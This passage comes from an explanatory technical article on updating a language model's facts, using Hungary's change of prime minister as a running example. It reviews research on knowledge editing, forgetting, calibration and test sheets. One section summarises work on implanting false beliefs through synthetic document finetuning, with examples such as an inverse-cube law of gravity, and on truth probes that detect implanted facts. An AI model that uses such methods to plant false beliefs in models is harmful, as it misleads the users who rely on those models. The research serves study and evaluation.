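| LoRA | 9.8% | 6.8% | 3.6% | 25.3% |
| MEMIT | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.5% | 27.0% |
| F-Learning | 7.1% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 28.7% |
| CoRSA | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.03% | 39.7% |

CoRSA was clearly best at suppressing the old answer, but on CounterFact it often failed to give the new one. It gave the old answer 1.3% of the time and the new one 39.7%, so about 59% of its replies must have contained neither, compared with about 65% for LoRA. A tester who only checks that "Orbán" has disappeared could therefore approve a model that now names another wrong person. CoRSA did better on MQuAKE, where it gave the new answer 67.2% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did better on CounterFact, with 66.3%.

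Old answers also returned later. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on CounterFact and then on MQuAKE, which has different facts. In Qwen3-4B, old answers from CounterFact returned in 17.1% of cases with LoRA, 12.7% with MEMIT, 10.5% with F-Learning and 7.7% with CoRSA. A developer who has checked the answer about Hungary should therefore check it again after every later update, even one unrelated to Hungary.

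CounterFact's new answers are false, so the original model was trained on little text that supports them. A model trained on text from late 2026 may already have stored Magyar as an answer, and the update then only has to make that answer more likely than Orbán. The fine-tuning experiment in *Set the Clock* suggests that this is easier than adding a new answer, because it brought out stored answers for 2022 without directly supplying them. For a model trained on no text about Magyar's government, the figures in the table are the better guide.

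CoRSA can also teach a model facts other than names. On a set of invented changes to software libraries, 20.4% of the programs that Qwen3-4B wrote after CoRSA training worked with the changed function on the first attempt, compared with 17.7% after LoRA training and 15.4% when the prompt described the change instead. So when a small model has to write code using a new fact, putting the fact in the prompt isn't always better than training the model on it.

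CoRSA can still make a model forget earlier facts that an update should leave intact. Nguyen and colleagues measured this forgetting after updating the model on facts that changed three times, such as a sequence of chief executives. Llama 3.1 8B forgot 27.5% with CoRSA and 55.3% with LoRA. A developer could try to preserve the model's knowledge of Orbán's years in office by adding dated pairs to the training data. For "Who was prime minister of Hungary in 2020?", Orbán would be the preferred answer and Magyar the rejected one.

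## Checking that the old belief has been displaced

An update can succeed on the question a developer trained for and fail on most others. Old answers can also come back after disappearing, as some did even after CoRSA training. Checking an update therefore takes several kinds of question. The tester should also ask them before the update, to avoid blaming it for errors the model already made.

### A test sheet for Hungary

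These eight questions are for a model without a search tool, asked in October 2026.

| Test | Question | Correct answer | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who is the prime minister of Hungary? | Péter Magyar | The new answer is missing or the old one still outweighs it |
| Paraphrased | Who leads the Hungarian government? | Péter Magyar | Training changed the answer to one wording only |
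| Dated in the past | Who was prime minister of Hungary in 2020? | Viktor Orbán | The update overwrote the past instead of giving the old answer an end date |
| Reversed | What office does Péter Magyar hold? | Prime minister of Hungary | The model gets from the office to the name but not from the name to the office |
| Consequence | Suggest three sitting heads of government for a panel on border policy. | Any suitable list without Orbán | The model can state the change but doesn't apply it |
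| Two-step | How many of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament does the prime minister's party hold? | 141 | The model lacks one of the facts or doesn't combine them |
| Challenge | After the direct question: Are you sure? I thought it was Viktor Orbán. | Still Magyar, ideally with the date he took office | The model gives up the new answer under light pressure |
| Unrelated | What is the capital of Hungary? | Budapest | The update damaged other knowledge |

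The tester should count how many replies contain the new answer, how many contain the old one and how many contain neither. A question about a consequence of the new fact is a valid test only if no training document answered it, because otherwise the model may be repeating a document.

Computed edits are especially likely to fail on the reversed question. ROME changes what a matrix returns for the key computed at the word "Hungary", but the question "What office does Péter Magyar hold?" doesn't contain that word.

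Two of the tests need follow-up questions. If the model fails the two-step question, the tester should ask separately which party Magyar leads and how many seats Tisza holds. If both answers are right, the model has the facts but didn't combine them. If the model fails the challenge, the tester should challenge a fact that the update didn't touch, for instance by claiming that Hungary's capital is Debrecen. If the model gives way there too, it is easily swayed in general, so its first failure is weak evidence about the update.

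One unrelated question is far too few to check whether an update has damaged the model's other knowledge. If the update has broken 10% of the model's other facts, the chance of missing the damage is 90% with one question. With 50 questions that the model answered correctly before the update, that chance falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

### Three measures of belief depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues tested implanted facts much more thoroughly. They define *belief depth* as how much an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training, and they measure it in three ways.

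*Generality* is whether the model uses the fact without being asked about it. One implanted falsehood was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A similar test for Hungary would ask how many years in total the leaders at the next EU summit have spent in office. The model would add at least sixteen years if it still counted Orbán as prime minister, but less than one if it counted Magyar.

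*Robustness* is whether the implanted fact holds up under scrutiny. To test this, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text that stated the fact, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns.

*Internal representation* concerns whether the model's vectors for the fact resemble those for true statements. The researchers tested this with truth probes, which are linear classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones.

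The main model was Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used 24 facts in four classes, according to how plausible the facts were.

| Class | Facts | Example | What the fact contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | 5 | A December 2024 uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
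| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge of the world |

The researchers compared three methods: a system prompt, AlphaEdit and SDF. For the first, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 prompts, each as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. In the behavioural tests, another model judged whether each reply fitted the true or the false version of the fact, and the researchers discarded ambiguous replies.

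| Method | Generality | Robustness | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | High, except for egregious facts | Drops substantially under challenge | Like true statements on the standard probe, except for the most egregious facts |
| AlphaEdit | Low | Low | Poor |
| SDF | High, though weaker for egregious facts | High, except for some egregious facts | Like true statements on the standard probe, but a stricter probe detects most facts |

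AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest, but SDF models applied implanted facts to questions several steps removed from the training documents. A model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. SDF models also gave the implanted answer in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean after training only on English documents, so a tester could add a Hungarian version of the direct question to the sheet.

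### How the implanted facts fared under challenge

Of the 24 facts for which the researchers publish conversations, the Kansas referendum is the most similar to a change of government. In reality, 59% of voters rejected the amendment, but in the implanted version it passed by 52% to 48%.

When the researchers warned the models about false fine-tuning and asked for the result, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model answered, contrary to its system prompt, that the amendment had failed. It also gave the amendment's real name, "Value Them Both", which the false account had changed. The AlphaEdit model gave the true result too, so the edit failed even under this change of prompt.

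In the debate, the SDF model defended the false result with details from its training, such as high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model defended it at first but eventually conceded that its account had problems, though it never said the amendment had failed. A tester who counts only changed answers would miss that concession.

Different tests can give opposite results on the same model. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also told an unmodified model to pretend that the false facts were true. It did well on direct questions but badly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. A high score on direct questions therefore doesn't show whether a model has adopted a fact or is only pretending to believe it.

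The researchers tried four ways of extending the reasoning of an SDF-trained Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens, but none consistently weakened the implanted facts. The model switched from one version of a fact to the other during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Extended reasoning may also fail to reveal an outdated answer, although the experiment didn't test this.

Documents in the prompt had much more effect than arguments. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, SDF models often abandoned the implanted fact. But a search result that supported the falsehood had a similar effect on the unmodified model, so these reversals show how strongly models follow retrieved text, not that the SDF models had retained the true belief. An updated model that correctly names Magyar could likewise go back to Orbán after retrieving an old page. If users will run the model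 with a search tool, the test sheet needs a version of the challenge that replaces the user's objection with an outdated article.

### What the truth probes detect

The researchers trained the standard probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects. It usually classed the implanted answer as true and the original as false, after both prompting and SDF. But the model dropped the prompted answers when challenged, so a good result on this probe doesn't show that an implanted fact will withstand challenge.

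The stricter probe's training examples included implanted facts. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 others without implanting them. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. After SDF, the probe missed every false fact from after the training cutoff and three of the five from before the cutoff, but it detected most of the less plausible ones.

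Detecting an implanted fact with a probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The probe partly relied on features that respond to things being normal or conventional, and the generated documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected that style. When asked whether it held any surprising beliefs, an SDF model often named the implanted fact, probably also because of the documents' wording. A developer who generates documents about Magyar should tell the generating model not to keep calling his victory unexpected.

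### What this suggests for officeholders

None of the 24 facts is a plain change of officeholder, so applying the results to Hungary takes some inference. By its date, "Péter Magyar is prime minister" belongs with the facts from after the cutoff, at least for a model whose training ended before May 2026. But the results for that class are a poor guide. Most of its false facts are claims that a surprising event, such as the fall of Assad, didn't happen, which the unmodified model already found plausible. For Hungary, the claim that nothing happened is the old answer, which the update has to displace. The scores also leave out the open questions that the models declined to answer, which in this class were about half for the unmodified model and about 20% for the SDF model.

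The facts from before the cutoff are a better comparison, because they contradict reports the model has read without contradicting how the world works. SDF did well on them, which suggests that it would also work for a new prime minister. The main reason for doubt is the amount of contrary text, since the Kansas vote had been in the news for only a year or two when Llama's training text ended, and Orbán was in office for sixteen years. But a model can accept Magyar's appointment without giving up anything it has learned about Orbán's years in power, while accepting the false Kansas result means rejecting the true one.

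The belief-depth tests also have no equivalent of the question about 2020, so a developer who borrows them has to add the dated questions.

### Learning an update without applying it

Other experiments used far less text per fact and got much worse results when they tested the fact's consequences. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, introduced the Knowledge Update Playground (KUP), a set of 1,000 invented but realistic updates about companies, people, landmarks and other subjects. They kept an update only if the models they tested rated the old fact true and the new one false. They then had GPT-4o write five news articles about each update and mixed these with real news about the same subjects.

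They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on this text in several ways. The simplest used only the articles, and another added versions rewritten in other styles. Their own method, *memory conditioned training*, starts each training example with a passage the model has written about the subject, followed by the article, but trains the model only on the article. For Hungary, the model might first write an encyclopedia entry that names Orbán. It then learns to predict a report about Magyar after part of that entry, so that text associated with the old answer also prompts the model to give the new one.

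The direct test used multiple-choice questions with four options. In one version, all three wrong options were invented. In the other, one of the wrong options was the old fact. The trained models wrote out what they remembered before choosing.

| Training | Llama: new fact, old not offered | Llama: new fact, old offered | Llama: old fact chosen | Mistral: new fact, old not offered | Mistral: new fact, old offered | Mistral: old fact chosen |
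|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 3.3% | 87.6% | 26.4% | 2.7% | 91.8% |
| Articles | 41.5% | 17.3% | 67.2% | 34.5% | 4.2% | 88.3% |
| Articles and rewritten versions | 41.1% | 19.7% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 40.4% | 41.4% |
| Memory conditioned training | 60.7% | 45.1% | 45.4% | 71.0% | 34.5% | 57.8% |

These models often picked the new fact when the other options were invented, but often picked the old one when it was included. After memory-conditioned training, for example, Mistral picked the new fact 71.0% of the time without the old one among the options and 34.5% of the time with it. When relevant passages were retrieved into the prompt, both models picked the new fact 93.0% of the time without the old one and 74.5% to 82.2% of the time with it. A multiple-choice test for Hungary should therefore always include Orbán as an option.

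A correct choice also didn't mean the model remembered the event accurately. Li and Goyal read 100 of the recollections that led to correct choices. A quarter only copied the options, and only 35% of the examples contained no invented detail. Both models were also better at explaining why something changed than at recalling names, numbers and dates. Poor recall of dates is a problem for questions about officeholders, because the date of the change determines which questions still have Orbán as the correct answer.

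The training loss could not replace these tests, because the models predicted the articles equally well whether or not they later answered the question correctly. They also predicted the new text much better than text with the old facts, yet still tended to answer with the old facts.

The indirect test used 60 handwritten questions about updates that both models had answered correctly in the direct test. Each asked for a list without naming the subject of the update. A model that has learned that the clothing company H&M left Russia, for instance, should not recommend its shops to someone in Moscow. Before this test, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on 4,200 questions and answers about the updates. The replies still stated the old fact 77.7% to 84.8% of the time, depending on the model and training method, and the new fact only 0.3% to 3.0% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives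 the best result as under 2%, but its own results include the 3.0%.)

The low figures for the new fact probably understate how well the models did. A good list of shops in Moscow can leave H&M out, which would count as stating neither fact. The share of replies that stated the old fact is better evidence, and it is around 80%. Putting the right passages in the prompt lowered it to 25.5%, while passages found by automatic retrieval lowered it only to 66.2%. These figures are rough because they come from just 60 questions and two small models, but the gap between knowing an update and applying it is too large to be due to chance.

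KUP and SDF seem to disagree about whether training can teach a fact's consequences, but they used very different amounts of training text. SDF used about 20 million tokens per fact, roughly 6,000 times the 3,300 or so in KUP's invented articles. SDF's documents also covered the consequences of each fact, and its main model was about nine times as large. Five articles about Magyar will probably teach a small model to recognise his name but not to leave Orbán off the panel.

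### Damage to unrelated facts

Contradicting what a model has learned may harm it more than adding something new. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in small models, mainly GPT-2 small.

1. Train the model on 2,000 facts, which serve as its old knowledge.
2. Train it on 1,000 new facts that don't conflict with them, and test the 2,000 again.
3. In a separate experiment, train a model that has learned both sets on 1,000 statements that contradict the new facts, and test the 2,000 again.

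Adding new facts with ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the old ones to about 93%. Accuracy stayed above 98% when the researchers changed only neurons that earlier training had hardly used. The 1,000 contradictions in the last step concern only the 1,000 new facts, so an ideal update would leave the other 2,000 intact. Afterward, accuracy on those 2,000 was only 18.2%.

The researchers also tried smaller numbers of contradictions, two knowledge-editing methods, and fine-tuning only the 8,000 neurons most relevant to the new statements. The table shows how many unrelated facts the model retained and, after the slash, how many contradictory statements it learned.

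| Method | 10 contradictions | 100 contradictions | 1,000 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 10.7% / 100% | 23.8% / 99.8% | 18.2% / 99.1% |
| 8,000 selected neurons | 59.6% / 98.8% | 54.2% / 96.9% | 19.9% / 99.6% |
| ROME | 89.1% / 24.0% | 43.1% / 30.0% | 15.2% / 16.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% / 0% | 97.6% / 0.4% | 60.5% / 19.8% |

MEMIT's good retention of unrelated facts with 10 and 100 contradictions means little, since it taught the model almost nothing. With ROME and 1,000 contradictions, the model lost about 85% of the unrelated facts and learned only 16% of the new statements.

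With full fine-tuning, ten contradictions did more harm than a thousand, so the number of contradictions can't explain the damage by itself. Training repeatedly on a handful of sentences may cause much of it, as O'Neill and colleagues' results with repeated statements would suggest. Clemente and colleagues needed twice as many epochs, or passes through the data, to teach contradictions by full fine-tuning, which gave more opportunity for damage. The extra epochs aren't the whole explanation, though, because LoRA training with the same settings for both kinds of update showed the same contrast. Clemente and colleagues also found severe losses in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

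It is less certain that additions are safe. In experiments by Zucchet and colleagues and by O'Neill and colleagues, models also forgot earlier facts while learning new ones that didn't contradict them. These experiments used different models and training settings from *In Praise of Stubbornness*, so they don't refute the contrast in that paper, but they show that avoiding contradictions is not enough to protect old knowledge.

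The 2,000 "old" facts are also a weak stand-in for what a model knows from its original training. The researchers had added them by fine-tuning shortly before the update, in single sentences, whereas a large model's original training data mentions Budapest in millions of contexts. An update about Hungary is therefore unlikely to wipe out four fifths of a current model's knowledge. The results are better evidence for the narrower claim that an update can damage knowledge of unrelated facts.

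Clemente and colleagues recommend keeping old and new knowledge side by side, each with its context, as people did when astronomers stopped classing Pluto as a planet. This may be easy for facts about officeholders, which can be dated. "Péter Magyar is prime minister of Hungary" contradicts thousands of undated sentences about Orbán, but "Péter Magyar became prime minister on 9 May 2026, after Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in office" is consistent with any that are correctly dated. A model might treat the second sentence as an addition and so be damaged less, but their experiments don't test this guess.

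They also trained classifiers to use a model's activations and gradients to recognise whether a statement was familiar to the model, new to it, or contradicted what it had learned. Accuracy was 94.7% with the pretrained GPT-2, so a developer might be able to pick out contradictory training sentences and rewrite them with dates. The test was fairly easy, though, because many of the new statements had invented names, such as "the Floating Academia of Zephyria". A classifier could recognise these names without detecting whether the model had learned the fact.

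### How an old answer survives while other facts fail

An update can leave Orbán as the answer to some questions and still break unrelated facts. The model gives the highest-scoring answer, and that answer's lead over the next candidate varies from question to question, so an update too weak to overturn a large lead can still overturn a small one.

Suppose that, for one wording of the question about Hungary, Orbán leads Magyar by 8 in log-odds. The update moves this by 5 in Magyar's favour, so Orbán still leads by 3, which gives him 95% of the probability the two men share. Suppose also that the model knows who the mayor of a small town is, but the mayor's name leads the nearest wrong name by only 2. If the update happens to move this by 3 in the wrong direction, the correct name falls behind by 1, and its share of the two names' probability drops from 88% to 27%. The side effect reverses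 the model's answer even though it is smaller than the intended change, because the mayor's initial lead was much smaller than Orbán's.

In this example the update has erased neither fact. Whatever gave the mayor his lead of 2 is still in the weights, and a shift of more than 1 in the other direction would make his name the answer again. O'Neill and colleagues' results on forgotten facts suggested that a model can stop giving a fact as its answer and still keep a stored trace of it. Clemente and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the 2,000 facts were gone or were still stored but scored lower than other answers.

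A tester could check whether the lost facts left a trace in the damaged model by retraining it on a tenth of them and then asking about the rest. If the model also recovered many of those, they must have left a trace, because the retraining didn't include them. A developer might then be able to repair the damage from an update by retraining on a small sample of the lost facts instead of all of them.

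The same distinction applies to the old answer. A model that names Magyar on every present-tense question may still strongly associate Orbán with the office, and it needs that association to answer the question about 2020. The test results should therefore show the model choosing Magyar over Orbán on every question about the present, and Orbán on every question about his years in office.

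## What updating does to calibration, and what can be repaired

An updated model can answer every test question correctly and still have misleading confidence. It may give "Péter Magyar" a probability of 0.55 even though its answers about updated facts are right 70% of the time. It may also assign higher probabilities than before to wrong answers about facts the update didn't cover. If the developer uses a separate confidence estimator, such as a classifier trained to predict whether an answer is correct, that estimator may still reflect the model's knowledge from before the update. These problems need separate tests because a model can have any one of them without the others.

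### What the confidence should be

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) compare an edited model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which revises its probabilities by the rules of probability theory. Nobody can work out what such a reasoner would conclude from a commercial model's training text, so they generated a small artificial corpus of 204 million tokens, made up of simple sentences covering 100,000 facts. They trained an 83-million-parameter model on this corpus from scratch and fitted the reasoner to the same sentences.

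The reasoner works by counting. If it has seen a subject paired with answer *a* in *n*ₐ sentences, it gives that answer the probability

$$P(a) = \frac{1 + n_a}{\sum_j (1 + n_j)}.$$

Take the earlier example of 900 passages that name Orbán and 100 that name Magyar, and suppose no other answer is possible. The reasoner gives Magyar a probability of 101/1,002, or 0.10. An update counts as a new observation with a stated weight. A weight of 1,000 raises Magyar's probability to 1,101/2,002, or 0.55, and raising it to 0.95 takes a weight of about 17,000. Hase and colleagues used both a fixed weight of 1,000 and the smallest weight that brings the new answer to 0.95.

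By this standard, an updated model should be only as confident as the evidence justifies. But the artificial world has no dates, so the reasoner counts 900 old passages about Orbán as evidence against Magyar. A reasoner that knew when each passage was written would find no contradiction and would give Magyar a probability close to 1.

The standard is more useful for facts that depend on the update. In the artificial world, where people studied affects what job they probably have. The reasoner therefore computes the probability of a job by averaging over the possible schools:

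$$P(\text{job}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\,P(\text{school}).$$

The same rule applies to the number of seats held by the prime minister's party. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.95 to Magyar being prime minister and 0.05 to Orbán, and probability 1 to Magyar's party having 141 seats and Orbán's having a different number. It should then assign 0.95 to 141 as the answer to the seat question. If it assigns only 0.10, its probabilities for the two answers are inconsistent, even if each looks reasonable alone.

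Hase and colleagues made 5,000 test cases and edited the model with rank-1 LoRA. The table covers cases where the update should also have changed the answer to a dependent question. The error is the average gap between the model's probability and the reasoner's.

| Question | Error before | Error after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The updated fact | 0.20 | 0.04 | 90% | 100% |
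| A dependent fact about the same subject | 0.34 | 0.59 | 97% | 1% |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 0.21 | 0.20 | 91% | 90% |

The edit brought the model's confidence in the updated fact close to the ideal and barely affected other subjects. But the model almost never changed its answer to the dependent question, so an answer that had usually been right became wrong. A calibration test limited to the updated facts would have missed this. The model was very small and handled simple logic badly even before the edits. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

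They also point out that an update may change a model's token probabilities but not the confidence it states in words, or the reverse. A developer might raise the probability of "Péter Magyar" to 0.95 while the model still adds "but I am only 80% sure". If the developer instead trains the model to always write "Péter Magyar, I am 80% sure", the name gets a probability of 1. Nobody knows which measure better reflects what an assistant has stored, so a tester should record both.

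### Confidence in the updated fact

*Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models* (Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration before and after editing in five base models and the assistant version of each. It compared ROME with two other methods: MEND, which uses small trained networks to turn gradients into edits, and IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights.

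The edits replaced true facts with false ones, such as Leonardo DiCaprio being a citizen of Syria. The researchers scored the original models against the true answers and the edited models against the false ones. They used the probability of the answer as the model's confidence.

They report the expected calibration error (ECE) and a signed score, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when the model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. The table shows their results for ROME on reworded questions from one of the two datasets.

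| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | Signed score before | Signed score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 18.4% | 52.9% | 0.057 | 0.106 | −0.032 | −0.104 |
| Llama 2 7B, assistant | 21.6% | 40.3% | 0.107 | 0.066 | +0.104 | +0.030 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0% | 69.0% | 0.127 | 0.143 | −0.123 | −0.143 |
| Llama 3 8B, assistant | 20.5% | 64.2% | 0.051 | 0.089 | +0.038 | −0.086 |
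| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.5% | 67.3% | 0.038 | 0.157 | −0.031 | −0.157 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, assistant | 16.4% | 65.2% | 0.044 | 0.126 | −0.016 | −0.126 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.8% | 37.9% | 0.052 | 0.049 | −0.015 | −0.021 |
| Mistral 7B, assistant | 20.6% | 43.9% | 0.065 | 0.041 | +0.053 | −0.005 |

The table leaves out the two Qwen models, which scored 0% before editing. Models of that size surely know some of these facts, so the zeros probably come from the format of their answers.

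Accuracy rose in all eight models, but the ECE got worse in five of them. The signed score fell in every model, which is what Hasegawa and colleagues mean by a shift towards underconfidence, but the models did not become less sure of their answers. For Llama 3 8B, average confidence (the signed score plus accuracy) rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while accuracy rose slightly more, from 0.25 to 0.69.

Calibration looked much better on the exact wording used for the edit, where Llama 3 8B was right 98.6% of the time after ROME and its ECE fell from 0.141 to 0.048. A developer who measures calibration only on that wording will therefore overestimate how well calibrated the model is.

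Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that the shift occurs because an edit counts as successful once the new answer is clearly ahead, so the method stops raising its probability. This could explain the results for ROME. It fits IKE less well, because Mistral 7B's confidence after IKE was 19 points below its accuracy on reworded questions, even though IKE has no optimisation that could stop early. Part of the explanation is simpler and applies to both methods. Accuracy counts a right answer in full whenever it ranks first, even with a probability of 0.55, so a model whose right answers lead by small margins will look underconfident.

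MEND often failed to teach the new answer, and its effects on confidence were inconsistent. After MEND, the assistant version of Llama 3 8B answered 32.9% of reworded questions correctly, and its confidence was 19 points too high. Overconfidence on updated facts may therefore mean that the model is confidently giving some other answer, while underconfidence can accompany a successful edit.

Training on human preferences pushes confidence the other way, as it does in unedited models. In the assistant versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, the two effects partly cancelled and the ECE fell. In the assistant versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.2, the edit went too far and the ECE rose. Even when the errors cancel on average, they may not cancel for any particular question.

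Underconfidence is a problem for users. Hasegawa and colleagues describe a help service that answers automatically when the model's probability exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person. If the threshold is 0.6 and the model gives the correct answer, "Péter Magyar", a probability of 0.55, the service passes the question to a person. Confidently repeating the old answer would be worse, because the service would send "Viktor Orbán", with a probability of 0.9, straight to the user.

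Because the new answers were false, as in CounterFact, these results may not carry over exactly to a real change of prime minister. A model that has already stored Magyar as an answer might end up more confident. The experiment also didn't test many edits in a row.

### A model that no longer knows which document to trust

Keeping a model current takes many updates, and these may affect its confidence in everything else. Anand (2026), in the single-author preprint *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested this by making 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B, an assistant model. Anand examined how the model chooses between its own answer and a document that contradicts it, using only facts that the edits didn't target.

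Suppose the question is what the capital of Hungary is, and the prompt contains a passage that says Debrecen. The margin is the log-probability of the alternative answer minus that of the remembered one:

$$M = \log P(\text{Debrecen}) - \log P(\text{Budapest}).$$

If Debrecen has a probability of 0.02 and Budapest 0.90, the margin is −3.8, which is large enough that the model clearly keeps its own answer. The margin's absolute value serves as the model's confidence in the decision. Some passages in the experiment agreed with the model's memory, some presented the other answer as a genuine update, some stated it as a plain falsehood, and some added an unsupported claim to authority.

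Anand uses a risk-coverage curve to measure whether this confidence helps a system decide when to decline to answer. Anand sorts the decisions from most to least confident and lets the system answer only the top part. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

In an invented example, a model makes eight decisions, two of them wrong. Before the update, those two have the lowest confidence. Afterwards, they have the second and fifth highest.

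| Decisions answered | Coverage | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| 6 | 75% | 0% | 33% |
| 8 | 100% | 25% | 25% |

The update leaves the overall error rate at 25%, but the system can no longer avoid mistakes by answering only when it is confident. As a result, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average risk over all eight possible cut-offs, rises from 0.05 to 0.29 (lower is better).

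The actual damage was smaller than in this example. The error rate in the most confident quarter of decisions rose from 21.7% to 34.2%, apparently after a LoRA update with cautious settings. The table compares that update with MEMIT and with random changes to the weights.

| Change to the weights | MMLU | Perplexity | Increase in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75% | 9.80 | 0 |
| Random noise, matched in size to the edits | 62.50% | 9.90 | 0.005 |
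| The most severe random noise | 37.25% | 25.97 | 0.088 |
| Cautious LoRA, 1,000 edits | 62.75% | 28.96 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT, 1,000 edits | 60.50% | 11.49 | 0.102 |

The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, was exactly the same after the LoRA update. Anand concludes that editing can damage the model's judgement about documents without reducing its accuracy. But every MMLU score in the paper is a multiple of 0.25%, which suggests a test of only 400 questions, so a real change of a point or two could go unnoticed. Perplexity almost tripled, so the update clearly damaged the model's ability to predict text. Random noise that did similar harm to perplexity raised the AURC by 0.088, nearly as much as LoRA's 0.107.

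The MEMIT results are better evidence that editing causes a particular kind of damage, because general deterioration doesn't explain them well. MEMIT raised the AURC more than the most severe noise did, yet the edited model's perplexity rose only from 9.80 to 11.49 and its MMLU score fell by about two points.

The usual calibration measure, expected calibration error (ECE), did not detect the problem. On MMLU, it was 0.296 before the LoRA edits and 0.299 after. The direction of the model's errors didn't reveal the problem either. LoRA made the model more likely to keep its own answers and MEMIT made it more likely to follow the documents, but both raised the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) by about 0.10.

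Anand also tested whether the content of the edits mattered by training the model on the same facts with their answers shuffled. After 100 edits, a more aggressive LoRA update compressed the margins about as much with shuffled answers as with the intended ones, so fine-tuning itself probably caused the compression. At 1,000 edits, the shuffled answers damaged the model too badly for a fair comparison. It is therefore unclear how much of the harm from the cautious LoRA update comes from learning new facts and how much from fine-tuning of any kind.

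The size of the effect is uncertain as well. On a second model, Mistral 7B, the increase in AURC was 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047 in three runs that differed only in the order of the same 1,000 edits. On Qwen, MEMIT gave nearly the same result in two orders, and the cautious LoRA result appears to come from a single order. The test also includes only facts that the original model answered correctly and confidently with all three prompt templates, which left 174 of 500.

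A final experiment used open-ended questions unrelated to the edits, with a search system that always retrieved a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. The unedited model answered 59.2% correctly, compared with 47.1% after the LoRA edits and 45.4% after MEMIT. Real searches will usually return fewer conflicts, but a search for who holds an office can similarly bring up both current and old pages.

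These results don't mean that one update about Hungary will make a model gullible or stubborn, because the harm came after 1,000 edits. That many edits also produced worse failures. AlphaEdit's MMLU score fell to 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.8% in three orderings of the edits, where guessing would score about 25%, yet the edited facts still passed their test every time. Anand ran AlphaEdit with fewer samples of ordinary text than its published settings call for, which may have contributed to these failures.

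Small experiments with truth probes give weaker evidence of damage beyond the trained fact. In Llama 3 8B, a probe scored true statements an average of 0.88 higher than false ones. After training on documents about a single false claim, such as a wrong way to bake cakes, the gap shrank to between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the claim. It stayed at 0.88 or 0.89 after training on two sets of ordinary conversations, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so falsehood isn't the only possible cause. The test had only 40 statements, and true updates such as Magyar's appointment may not have the same effect.

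### Whether an old confidence estimator still works

Many systems take confidence from a separate estimator instead of the model's raw probabilities. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) ask whether such an estimator stays accurate as the model learns, without the estimator being retrained. They call this property persistent calibration.

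An estimator can score well just by learning which kinds of question are easy, such as those about European capitals, and which are hard, such as those about minor poets. It will do well on most versions of a model, because most versions answer the same questions correctly. But it will give the same confidence before and after the model learns a particular fact. In the Hungary example, it might have learned that models are usually right about heads of government, and would then give "Orbán" as much confidence as "Magyar".

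To detect this, Wang and colleagues use a *knowledge contrast set*. They take two checkpoints of one model and keep only the questions that one answers correctly and the other incorrectly. A good estimator should assign higher confidence to the correct answer. An estimator that uses only the question can't, because the question is the same for both checkpoints.

The confidences need an adjustment before scoring, because exactly one of the two answers is correct in every pair. Suppose the earlier checkpoint's answer has a confidence of 0.6 and the later one's has 0.7. If the answers were independent, the chance that only the earlier one is right would be 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the chance that only the later one is right would be 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. These add up to 0.46, so the adjusted confidences are 0.18/0.46 = 0.39 and 0.28/0.46 = 0.61. In general,

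$$p_1' = \frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)}.$$

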